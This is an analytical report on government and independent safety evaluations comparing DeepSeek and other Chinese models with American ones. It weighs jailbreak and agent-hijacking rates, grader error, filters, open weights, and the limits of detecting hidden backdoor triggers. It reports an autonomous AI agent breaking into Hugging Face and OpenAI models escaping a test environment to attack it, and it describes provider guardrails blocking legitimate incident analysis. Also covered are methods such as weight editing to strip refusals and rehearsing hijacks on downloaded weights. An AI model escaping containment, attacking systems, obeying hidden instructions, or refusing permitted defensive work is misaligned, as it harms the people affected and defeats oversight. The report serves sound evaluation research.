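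NIST reported that one American model, GPT-5-mini according to Axios, was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. CAISI had picked a smaller American model to match V3.1's performance, and it acknowledged that the comparison had limits, Daily Security Review reported. V3.1 was known for undercutting OpenAI on price, but AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, and models differ in how many tokens they use. A model that charges half as much per token but uses three times as many costs 50% more. Ticong reported that CAISI counted everything a model needed to finish a task, including retries.

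If GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than V3.1, then V3.1 cost about 54% more than GPT-5-mini. According to CryptoRank, CAISI used API prices, so the figure doesn't apply to a company that hosts V3.1 itself, whose costs depend on its hardware and how fully that hardware is used. API prices can also change quickly. CryptoRank cited the testing firm Artificial Analysis as saying that DeepSeek's newest models performed as well as before at less than half the official API price. If V3.1 had cost half as much per token and used the same number of tokens, it would have been about 23% cheaper than GPT-5-mini. The cost finding was therefore probably out of date by the time most people read it. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026, it was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

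NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January 2025. The growth looks especially dramatic because DeepSeek was little known until that month. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users, because a company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers, while an automated system may download the same files every day.

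Other measures of adoption conflict. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Ticong reported that this was about 25% more than the American open-weight model, presumably gpt-oss, received in its first month. But gpt-oss was downloaded more. In December, CAISI wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face in its first month as R1 had in its own, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Therefore, gpt-oss must have had at least twice as many first-month downloads as R1. NIST's statement that DeepSeek lags in adoption is true for downloads but false for OpenRouter queries.

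### CAISI's caveats

CAISI's full report includes caveats that NIST left out of its press release. According to Daily Security Review, the researchers described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas and set-ups they had tested, and wanted later work to cover more kinds of deployment.

The researchers also found that developers' own benchmark scores did not always match CAISI's, particularly in software engineering, where the developers' scores tended to be higher. They attributed the differences to the software around the model, the number of tokens it could use, the available tools, variations in the dataset and chance. CAISI noted in its GLM-5.2 assessment that its scores on SWE-bench Verified still tend to be lower than other testers'. This affects both American and Chinese models, but not necessarily equally, because a set-up may suit one model better than another. A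 difference of two or three points in the table above is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. The 30-point gaps on the hacking benchmarks are much harder to attribute to the set-up.

The evaluation also contains no evidence of a backdoor, malicious code or spying in DeepSeek's weights, as Hartford stressed. NIST's statement that hijacked agents "exfiltrated user login credentials" may have given some readers the opposite impression, but those agents were following a simulated attacker's instructions and sent the credentials to the attacker, not to DeepSeek.

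## Do the results show that Chinese models are less safe than American ones?

The 2025 tests show that DeepSeek's models had much weaker safeguards than the best-protected American models, but those tests alone don't show that Chinese models are less safe in general or that nationality explains the gap. DeepSeek's were the only Chinese models in Cisco's test of R1 and in CAISI's September evaluation, and one American model did about as badly as R1. Later tests with more Chinese models do find a gap between the two countries on average, but results vary widely within each country.

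### What 50 requests can show

Cisco's researchers drew their 50 requests at random from HarmBench, and a different draw would have given somewhat different rates. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The attack on R1 worked for all 50 requests, but if its true success rate across HarmBench were 93%, it would still work for all 50 in about one draw out of 40. R1's interval therefore runs from 93% to 100%.

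The table gives the interval for each model. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap from R1 at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally vulnerable.

| Model | Successful attacks out of 50 | 95% interval for the rate | p-value against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 50 | 93–100% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 86–99.5% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 73–94% | 0.012 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 49–77% | under 0.001 |
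| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 23–51% | under 0.001 |
| o1-preview | 13 or 28 | 15–40% or 41–70% | under 0.001 |

If R1 and Llama were equally weak, a gap at least as large as 50 successful attacks against 48 would still appear about half the time by chance. The two models' 100 results include two failed attacks. If those results were divided at random into two groups of 50, then wherever the first failure landed, 49 of the remaining 99 places would be in the same group, so the second failure would join it 49.5% of the time. That percentage is the p-value from Fisher's exact test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 100% and 96%, Cisco would have needed about 200 requests per model, which is the whole of HarmBench's standard set.

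GPT-4o was probably somewhat harder to jailbreak than R1, since luck alone would produce a gap as large as theirs about once in 80 tries. The other three models' results are much further from R1's, whichever figure for o1-preview is correct.

The intervals reflect only chance in the choice of requests, not the effects of the attack's settings or grading mistakes. The two intervals for o1-preview don't overlap, so whatever the team did differently between its two publications probably affected the results more than the choice of requests did.

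The table is also weak evidence about countries, because it includes only one Chinese model. If nationality made no difference and the six models fell in random order, the Chinese one would still come last one time in six. The American models' results span 70 percentage points, while R1 is four points from the nearest of them. The ranking could be explained more simply by how heavily each developer had protected its model. Under the same attack, Llama 3.1 and Cygnet, the hardened variant of Llama 3, scored near opposite ends of the scale.

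### Differences within each country

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, its non-reasoning model V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's closed model o3-mini. GPT-4o graded every reply for safety. The largest test had 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. Llama replied safely to 52.9% of them and R1 to 51.6%, a difference that could be due to chance even with so many prompts. V3 replied safely to only 38.8%, and o3-mini to 70.1%.

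The other tests concerned cybersecurity, and the ranking of the open-weight models varied between them. R1 replied safely to 7% of requests for help with cyberattacks, against 27% for Llama, but V3 did better than Llama on requests to run unsafe code, 82% to 70%. In simulated phishing conversations, all the open-weight models attacked at least 96% of the time, while OpenAI's closed model, o3-mini, did so only 5% of the time. o3-mini came first in all four tests, and the clearest division was between it and all the other models.

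The same experiment included DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.3, which scored lower than the original Llama on all four tests. The largest drop, from 70% to 43%, was on unsafe code. DeepSeek made the distilled model by training Llama further, so the extra training is the likely cause. This is better evidence than Cisco had for its suggestion that DeepSeek's training methods damage safeguards, but it applies to the distilled model, not to R1.

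*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) studies how state censorship carries over into AI models. It covers four Chinese and four American models and measures brittleness, the share of a model's refusals that a jailbreak later overturned.

| Model | Country | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | 8.3% | 31.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | US | 15.6% | 38.0% | 34.6% |
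| GPT-5.5 | US | 63.6% | 60.4% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | US | 81.4% | 91.1% | 73.9% |
| **American group** | | **40.7%** | **52.1%** | **48.0%** |
| Qwen3.8 Max | China | 67.6% | 38.5% | 50.7% |
| Doubao | China | 69.4% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 73.6% | 84.4% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek | China | 87.5% | 57.6% | 26.6% |
| **Chinese group** | | **74.5%** | **65.9%** | **60.2%** |

The Chinese group did much worse in English, which is the best evidence here for a national difference. But the American average depends heavily on which models it includes. OpenAI's two models average 72.5% in English, almost the same as the Chinese group, and the American advantage comes from Claude and Gemini. The gap also shrinks from 34 points in English to 14 in Chinese and 12 in French. DeepSeek's model was the most brittle of the eight in English but the second least brittle in French. Each model's percentage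 is also based only on the requests it initially refused, so a model that refuses very little is measured on a different set of requests from one that refuses a lot.

Chinese models also differ from one another on a Chinese safety benchmark. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares four of them, and Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 gave substantially fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. Knowing only that a model was Chinese would have been little help in predicting its result.

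Another Chinese-made test, *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), even reversed the usual ranking. It tested nine models for use in schools, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and two versions of DeepSeek's V4, and the Chinese models led on safety. Their lead was widest on content that is sensitive specifically in Chinese classrooms, and narrower on requests that would be harmful anywhere. GPT-5.4 and Claude still resisted jailbreaks best, but only 100 of the 1,000 safety items were jailbreaks, while 750 checked whether a model declined, redirected or answered an ordinary request appropriately. The Chinese and American leads therefore probably reflect different skills, and the overall ranking depends on how many items a benchmark devotes to each. HarmBench has the opposite tilt, since its list of harms came from American companies' policies.

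### Filters on one side of the comparison

If a tester attacks GPT-5 through OpenAI's API but runs DeepSeek's model from its downloaded weights, only GPT-5 has system-level safeguards around it. The test then compares a protected product with a bare model.

In the security and safeguard tests for its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards on, including any filters for particular subjects, because that is what the public gets. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4 and Kimi K2.6 without adding any filters, because that is what a company gets if it hosts them itself.

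NIST did not give the corresponding settings in its release on the September 2025 evaluation. CAISI probably tested the public versions of GPT-5 and Opus 4 with their filters on, as it did with newer models in 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

Whether the mismatch is unfair depends on what the reader wants to know. The comparison suits a company choosing between OpenAI's API and an unfiltered copy of DeepSeek's model on its own servers, because those are the two things tested. It is much less useful to a company that would put its own filter around DeepSeek's model, as Hartford advises anyone building a product to do. It can't show which developer trained its model better, because some of the American models' resistance may come from their filters.

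In 2026, CAISI had versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the system-level safeguards switched off, which it used to measure what the models could do. If it had also tried its jailbreaks on these versions, it could have reported how much of the resistance came from the models and how much from the filters.

The filters probably don't explain most of the 2025 jailbreak gap, though. If CAISI ran OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, from its weights, as it ran DeepSeek's, no filter protected it. NIST reported a combined compliance rate of 8% for the four American reference models. If that is a simple average, gpt-oss's rate was at most 32%, far below R1-0528's 94%, and it could have been that high only if the other three models never complied.

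### Hartford's objections and the gpt-oss control

Hartford disputes NIST's interpretation of its jailbreak finding, but not the finding itself. He thinks CAISI should have tested other open models, such as Llama, Mistral and Falcon, and would then have found that open models generally have fewer safety layers than proprietary ones.

He overlooks gpt-oss, an open-weight model that resisted CAISI's jailbreak, but he is probably right about Llama. It did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, and if CAISI had included it, the September results might have shown an American model close to DeepSeek's. The Commerce Secretary would then have found it much harder to present the evaluation as a contest between American and "adversary" AI.

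The comparison with gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, rules out open weights as the whole explanation, but one model can't show that American open-weight models are usually robust. The company that built gpt-oss also had a different budget and different priorities for safety training than DeepSeek, so nationality isn't the only difference between them. To isolate the effect of nationality, a tester would need to take several open-weight models from each country, built by companies of similar means, and attack them all in the same way.

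Hartford also disputes the control, calling gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but he gives no success rate or method. He and CAISI could both be right, because CAISI reported on one common technique and Hartford, who makes uncensored models for a living, knows many others.

He calls the evaluation "advocacy research" because outsiders can't reproduce its private benchmarks. This matters little for the jailbreak result, which he accepts and which other testers have found with public prompts. It matters more for the hijacking result, because CAISI describes its current hijacking test as private. If the 2025 version was too, outsiders can't check the 12-fold figure.

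Hartford attributes the weak safeguards to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, and he accuses NIST of misrepresenting "a resource issue" as a threat. Neither he nor NIST gives spending figures. If he is right, the risk to a company that deploys the model is the same. But his explanation would undercut the claim about Chinese models in general, because an American company that spent equally little would presumably produce an equally weak model, and DeepSeek could fix the problem by spending more. He suggests checking this by comparing DeepSeek's models with earlier American ones, which CAISI did not do in September.

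His argument about censorship is stronger, because CAISI tested for Chinese talking points but not for American ones. CAISI's results can show that DeepSeek's models lean towards Beijing, but not that they are more biased overall than American models.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each estimates it accurately. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. That comparison would be meaningless however many patients took part.

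Published jailbreak studies make this kind of mistake, comparing success rates that were measured differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival attack on the same model. The first attack got 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the second got one. The researchers then put harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 without any jailbreak, up to 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which used a different grader, had reported 88% on the same requests for the best of 17 jailbreaks.

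The DeepSeek tests used different attack methods. Cisco allowed many prompts per request, while CAISI reported on a single technique in September 2025 and by July 2026 was using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. Cisco's 100% for R1 and CAISI's 94% for R1-0528 therefore don't show that DeepSeek's update made its model slightly safer. Comparisons within a single test are much more reliable, because the tester has at least tried to use the same method on every model.

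The requests can also differ in quality. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from one well-known set and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on prompts like these is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

Then there is the grader, which is usually another AI model. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the tester will report

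reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose an attack works half the time on each of two models, and the grader judges 80% of the replies from each model correctly. On the first model, the grader counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the tester reports a success rate of 46%. On the second, it counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the tester reports 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from differences in how the grader judges the two models' replies.

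*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a grader missed by as much as 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four commonly used graders, including HarmBench's own, against human labels of 6,642 replies to HarmBench requests. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. The test was harsh because it used only replies that one automatic grader had already marked as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any grader would get right. Still, the result suggests that jailbreak rates from purely automatic grading are often too high, especially after many tries. Cisco had people verify its jailbreaks, which makes its figures more trustworthy on this point.

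R1 is also hard to compare with OpenAI's o1 because R1 shows its reasoning, while OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that R1's reasoning was less safe than its final answers on most benchmarks. A tester who grades both will therefore tend to report a higher rate of unsafe responses for R1 than one who grades only the answers, and can't grade o1 the same way.

Grading errors could not plausibly produce CAISI's headline gap of 94% against 8%. If the attack had really worked equally often on both sides of the test, the grader would have had to mark at least 88% of R1-0528's harmless replies as harmful, or else miss at least 84% of the American models' harmful ones. A grader that guessed at random would have put both sides near 50%. Grading errors are a serious objection only to small gaps, such as those among the open-weight models.

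Testers who run downloaded weights also choose the text that surrounds each request, such as standing instructions to be safe. Customers never see this choice. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) covers models with and without such instructions and warns against uncritically using attack success rates to judge a model. Cisco wrote in May 2026 that rates from single exchanges alone "may be an insufficient basis for safety and security decisions". NIST argues in its own guidance that evaluators get more valid results if they state the statistical model behind their analysis, but its September 2025 release gave neither a statistical model nor a margin of error for any of its rates.

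### Whether refusing makes a model safe

Most of these tests treat a refusal as a safe result, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score despite being useless. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question the assumption that refusing is safe.

AI guardrails can hinder people responding to an attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the repository where DeepSeek publishes its weights, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and stolen credentials. Its staff needed AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished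 in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials and the attack data inside the company.

Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the model that failed Hugging Face came from a leading American company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The following week, OpenAI announced that two of its own models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

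The filters that blocked Hugging Face are the kind that improve an American model's score in a jailbreak test. They treat defenders and attackers alike when both submit the same material. But the case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 can distinguish between them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a plainly malicious purpose, though it never refused to develop working exploits step by step as an agent. An attacker would have found it just as helpful as Hugging Face did. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

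Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argued that officials should not sort models into good and bad by country of origin, since a ban on Chinese models would have kept Hugging Face from using the one that worked. This is a fair point, but who ran the model mattered at least as much. Hugging Face avoided the filters by hosting a model itself, and an American open-weight model might also have worked, if one had been capable enough.

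A model can also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, DeepSeek's model refused 90.3% of English-language requests about China and 11.1% of those about foreign countries. A test that treated every refusal as safe would count this censorship as safety. *Who Judges the Judges?* found that MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5 refused much more often than DeepSeek-V3.2, including when they had no good reason to, and that the refusal rate alone did not explain which models were safest.

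American models' caution can also lead them to refuse harmless requests, but in ordinary use this effect may be small. Zhou and colleagues tried 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, and o3-mini fully or partly refused 7.2% of them, compared with 4% for R1. That difference could be due to chance, and it is far smaller than the gap between the two models on harmful requests. But a benchmark of everyday questions won't show how often filters interfere with unusual work, such as analysing a live attack, as Hugging Face had to.

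The worry about refusals doesn't apply to agent hijacking, because no legitimate user wants an assistant that obeys instructions a stranger has hidden in an email. For a company deciding whether to build an agent on DeepSeek's 2025 models, CAISI's hijacking result is therefore harder to dismiss than its jailbreak result, even though the benchmark is private and filters may have helped the American models. But the result is a poor guide to Chinese models in general. In July 2026, none of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2.

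## What can a tester learn from downloaded weights, and what stays out of reach?

Anyone who doubts CAISI's figures for DeepSeek or GLM-5.2 can download the same models and test them, which is impossible with GPT-5. For a government that expects Washington to exaggerate, being able to check matters more than any assurance from CAISI. But the download contains only the model, not the data used to train it, the service the developer runs around it, or the developer's reasons for building it that way.

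### What the developer no longer controls

A tester who uses a company's API depends on that company. The company can refuse to open an account or close it halfway through the test, and its staff can watch the test because every prompt passes through its servers. If it recognised the account, it could also send the tester's requests to a more cautious model or temporarily tighten its filters. There is no evidence that DeepSeek or any other company has done this to a tester, but it can't be ruled out. Testing a downloaded copy avoids this problem, because the developer need not even know that a test is taking place.

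Self-hosting also keeps private benchmark questions from the company under test. CAISI has less protection when it tests closed American models. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, it queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud-based APIs, so the firms running those services received the prompts, though they may have agreed not to keep them.

A tester with the weights can also establish exactly which model it tested. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single weight changes the code. If a laboratory in Maryland and one in Shanghai compute the same code, they have the same file, and the developer can't dismiss an embarrassing result by saying the tester had the wrong version. CAISI named Hugging Face as its source for GLM-5.2 but did not list the codes, although listing them would have taken almost no effort.

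The developer also cannot change a copy that someone else already has. In May 2026, FAR.AI published a test of V4-Pro that it had run through DeepSeek's API. Since September, DeepSeek has answered requests for V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash, so nobody can now repeat the test the way FAR.AI ran it. CAISI tested V4-Pro from its weights, and any organisation that keeps a copy and has enough hardware will be able to test the same model in ten years. The hardware needed is substantial, since V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each.

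### What a rerun is worth

Independent checks can reduce doubt about a published result. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a result is wrong because the tester made a mistake or cheated. Three independent laboratories then rerun the test. If the result is wrong, each has a 50% chance of exposing the error. If it is right, none will report an error. If all three reruns agree with the original, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 3%.

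The chance that three laboratories all miss a real error is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should now believe that the chance of an error is

(0.2 × 1/8) ÷ (0.2 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.025 ÷ 0.825 ≈ 3%.

One successful rerun would have lowered the chance that the result was wrong to 11%, and two would have lowered it to 6%. A much more skeptical reader, who initially thought the result was 60% likely to be wrong, would put that chance at about 16% after three successful reruns.

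These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that the laboratories are independent. If all three used the same faulty software to grade the replies, they would all catch the error or all miss it, so together they would count as a single rerun and the sceptic would stop at 11%. Reruns also can't show whether the test was sensible, because three laboratories could faithfully reproduce a success rate on requests that were never dangerous.

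If the benchmark is private, nobody outside CAISI can rerun it, and the sceptic stays at 20%. CAISI could repeat the test and might catch an honest mistake, but that wouldn't reassure a reader who suspects CAISI of cheating.

### Which results outsiders can rerun

CAISI's private benchmarks mostly cover safeguards, the subject in dispute. Its GLM-5.2 assessment measured the model's capabilities on nine benchmarks, eight of them public. It measured resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks on three more, all private and built by CAISI. A Chinese laboratory could therefore check CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2's mathematics without much trouble, but it cannot rerun the tests behind the warnings about safeguards.

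CAISI has good reasons not to publish its jailbreaks, since they would help people who want to misuse the model. But withholding test materials makes its results less credible, including those that have nothing to do with safety. CAISI (2026) found that V4-Pro looked about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's own set. That set included two benchmarks that outsiders can't freely run. On one of them, PortBench, where a model rewrites software in a different programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

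Either side might have picked benchmarks for their results, DeepSeek to make its model look better and CAISI to make it look worse. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results, but readers have to take its word for that. Publishing the list before the test would prove it. For the private questions, CAISI could publish a hash of the file beforehand and later let an institute that both sides accept inspect the questions. This would rule out changing the questions after seeing the scores, but it wouldn't prevent CAISI from writing unfair ones.

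Outsiders can't check that R1-0528 complied with exactly 94% of CAISI's malicious requests, but they can test the same weights with public ones. If the model complies with most of those too, that is a good reason to believe it complies with most such requests in general, even though CAISI's figure remains unchecked. Other testers' jailbreaks of DeepSeek models already give that kind of support.

### The same file can give different results

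Two laboratories with identical weights can still get different scores if they run the model with different settings. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions. Without that prompt, scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower.

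A hostile tester could easily cheat by running a rival's model with poor settings and truthfully reporting the low score. CAISI guarded against this by first trying to reproduce the developers' own results. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings for V4-Pro and matched the company's reported score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science. It did the same for GLM-5.2 on GPQA and a mathematics test. These checks are good evidence that CAISI wasn't handicapping the models in general.

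These checks are weaker evidence about security. A set-up that is fair for science questions can still be unfair in a hijacking test, for example if the tester leaves out standing instructions that a sensible company would give its agent. CAISI could not check its security set-up by reproducing Z.ai's results, because Z.ai had not published any on agent security or safeguards. A developer that disagreed with CAISI's security figures could help by publishing its own, along with the settings.

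### The service around the model

Most people who use DeepSeek's chatbot have never downloaded the weights, and they can learn only part of what they would want to know from a test of them. CAISI warned that DeepSeek's API might give different results. The hosted service could be safer than the weights if a filter catches harmful requests, and it could be more heavily censored if a filter blocks political subjects that the model itself would discuss. FAR.AI's 2026 test of V4-Pro through DeepSeek's API still reported attack success rates of 98–100%, so any filters DeepSeek was running did little against those attacks.

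A company can also protect its service in ways that an attack success rate hardly reflects. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that American developers limit access through their APIs and monitor use in real time. A developer that closes an abusive account after fifty suspicious requests prevents a good deal of harm, but a tester who sent only ten and got answers to all of them would record ten failures and miss that protection. DeepSeek could protect its own API this way, but not copies of its models that others run.

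The CSIS analysts also argued that open design makes DeepSeek's model especially vulnerable to jailbreaks, since users can alter its safety mechanisms. This confuses two different weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt and doesn't change the weights, so an open-weight model can still resist one, as gpt-oss resisted the jailbreak CAISI used. None of the American tests of DeepSeek measured what happens when users alter the weights.

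### Why prompts give only a lower bound

Someone who has a model's weights can train it further or edit it until it stops refusing requests. Engineers call one family of such edits "abliteration". In its summary of the GLM-5.2 results, CAISI (2026) warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. CAISI did not test any model altered in this way, so it described its prompt-based results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

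An attacker who has a model's weights can get harmful requests answered either by prompting the model or by altering the weights, and a capable attacker will use whichever works better. The share of harmful requests they can get answered is therefore at least the share that prompting achieves, and may be much higher. CAISI measured the prompting share at 94% for R1-0528, so the true figure lies between 94% and 100%, and altering the weights could add at most six percentage points. For a model that refuses almost every prompt, the true figure could be anywhere from a few per cent to 100%, and prompting can't narrow that range.

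This reduces gpt-oss's advantage over DeepSeek's models. Its resistance to malicious prompts would still protect a company whose staff or customers type them into a chatbot, but it is little protection against a criminal who has the skill to alter a downloaded copy or finds one that somebody else has altered. To learn how much the two models differ for that criminal, a tester would have to remove the safeguards from both and measure how useful each one still was.

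Closed models are different because customers can't edit the weights. Outsiders can mostly only prompt GPT-5, so a prompt-based test covers most of the relevant risk. The test can still understate that risk, though to a lesser extent, because someone may find a better prompt.

Hijacking doesn't fit this pattern. The victim controls the weights and has no reason to strip out the model's defences, and the attacker can only write an email or a calendar invitation. Open weights still help the attacker, because he can download the model his target uses and practise on it as often as he likes without anyone noticing. With a closed model, he would have to practise on the developer's servers, where the developer might spot him.

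One CAISI test resembles this rehearsal. An automated system proposes one attack after another on a particular model and keeps the best so far. It worked better against GLM-5.2 than the public attacks did. The system needed more attempts to break GLM-5.2 than the other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for the closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because CAISI ran the search on only one harmful task, with one way of delivering it.

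### A failure proves more than a clean result

A tester who gets a harmful answer from a model has shown that the model can give one, whatever the flaws in the rest of the testing. With open weights, the tester's motives hardly matter either, because anyone who doubts the result can reproduce it on their own copy if they have the prompt and settings. But testers rightly don't publish working jailbreaks, so only people they trust with the prompt can do this. CAISI could send its evidence to DeepSeek privately, and DeepSeek could confirm or deny it within a day.

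A clean result proves much less, partly because a benchmark can be small. CAISI's private benchmark of malicious hacking requests has 30 items. A model that would comply with 9.5% of all such requests has about a one in 20 chance of refusing all 30, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a compliance rate that high. With 300 requests, the same one in 20 chance would correspond to a compliance rate of about 1%.

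Larger samples don't solve the problem, because these limits apply only to requests like the ones in the test. V4-Pro refused every harmful request that FAR.AI put to it plainly. A tester who made thousands more plain requests would have kept getting refusals, and might have reported that the safeguards were excellent even though they failed as soon as someone tried a jailbreak.

The hardest case is a hidden trigger, a particular word, phrase or situation that makes the model behave differently than it does in tests. NIST assigns its centre to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Suppose a developer had trained a model to write sabotaged code whenever a prompt contained a certain sequence of eight words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^32 such sequences, and a machine trying a billion every second would need about three million billion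 years to test them all.

Testers have to guess which inputs might change a model's behaviour. CrowdStrike guessed that politically sensitive words might matter to a Chinese model and found an effect, but a trigger that nobody thinks of would go unnoticed. Having the weights helps somewhat, because researchers can examine the model's internal activity as well as its replies, but no known method can identify every such input from a large model's weights. NIST's September 2025 release listed no test for backdoors among its findings, so the absence of a reported backdoor is very weak evidence that none exists. The evaluation doesn't give American officials grounds to suspect a backdoor or let DeepSeek claim that its models have none.

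The weights also contain very little information about how the developer made them. Stanford CRFM recorded that R1's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens drawn from "diverse sources". When someone asked in one of DeepSeek's public code repositories what its web crawler was called, nobody answered. A researcher can sometimes show that a model has memorised a text by getting the model to recite it, but no one can reconstruct a full list of the training data from the weights, or show that a given document was never in it.

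A developer's intentions are even harder to learn from its model's weights. A company that spent little on refusal training because it was short of money could end up with the same weights as one that spent little because it didn't care. Similarly, a developer might train in political bias deliberately to satisfy a regulator, or its model might absorb the bias by accident from Chinese news sites. An outsider would need internal documents or former employees to tell these cases apart. The difference matters a lot to the Commerce Department's description of DeepSeek as "adversary AI", because "adversary" implies something about motive and the tests measured only behaviour.

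### Who can test whom

DeepSeek's openness gives American testers access that Chinese testers mostly lack. A laboratory in Beijing can download gpt-oss or Llama and do everything to it that CAISI did to R1, but it can't do the same with the leading American models. OpenAI's list of countries where its API is available omits mainland China and Hong Kong, and the company warns that using the service from an unlisted place may get an account blocked. According to heise online's *OpenAI warns Chinese*, OpenAI told users in China that it would start blocking their API access on 9 July 2024.

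Anthropic goes further, barring organisations that are more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those organisations operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). It had found that Chinese companies were gaining access to its services through foreign subsidiaries. The announcement makes no exception for safety research.

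| Model | What CAISI can test | What a tester in China can test within the developers' terms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro | The weights | The weights |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | The weights | The weights |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The public version, and one with system-level safeguards off | Nothing |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | The public version, and one with system-level safeguards off | Nothing |

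Allied governments can see more than the table shows. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It also switched off some protections during the tests so the British team could probe the others one at a time. The team could therefore test both OpenAI's models and the filters around them, while anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights gets only the model.

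The restrictions don't always work. The Chinese-made school benchmark ELBench included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, so its creators got replies from both somehow. But a tester who has to work around a company's terms is in a poor position to publish a damaging result, and may lose access before finishing. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival's answers. Like distillation, a large safety test sends thousands of systematic prompts from a few accounts, so an automated detector could easily confuse the two.

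Even if CAISI published every question from its 2025 evaluation, a Chinese laboratory could rerun the tests on only four of the seven models, the open-weight ones: DeepSeek's three and gpt-oss. CAISI's hijacking comparison set R1-0528 against GPT-5 and Opus 4, which are both closed. The laboratory could confirm how often DeepSeek's model was hijacked, but it would have to trust CAISI's figures for the American models, which the 12-fold ratio depends on. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably accept that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak but doubt that American ones are much stronger.

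Even friendly testers can lose access to a closed model overnight. In June 2026, people outside the United States were cut off from Anthropic's latest models. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, saw this as free publicity for China's open alternatives. Anthropic restored worldwide access to its Fable 5 model on 1 July. A European university halfway through a study of that model would have had to pause until then, but no one could have interrupted a study of R1's downloaded weights in this way.

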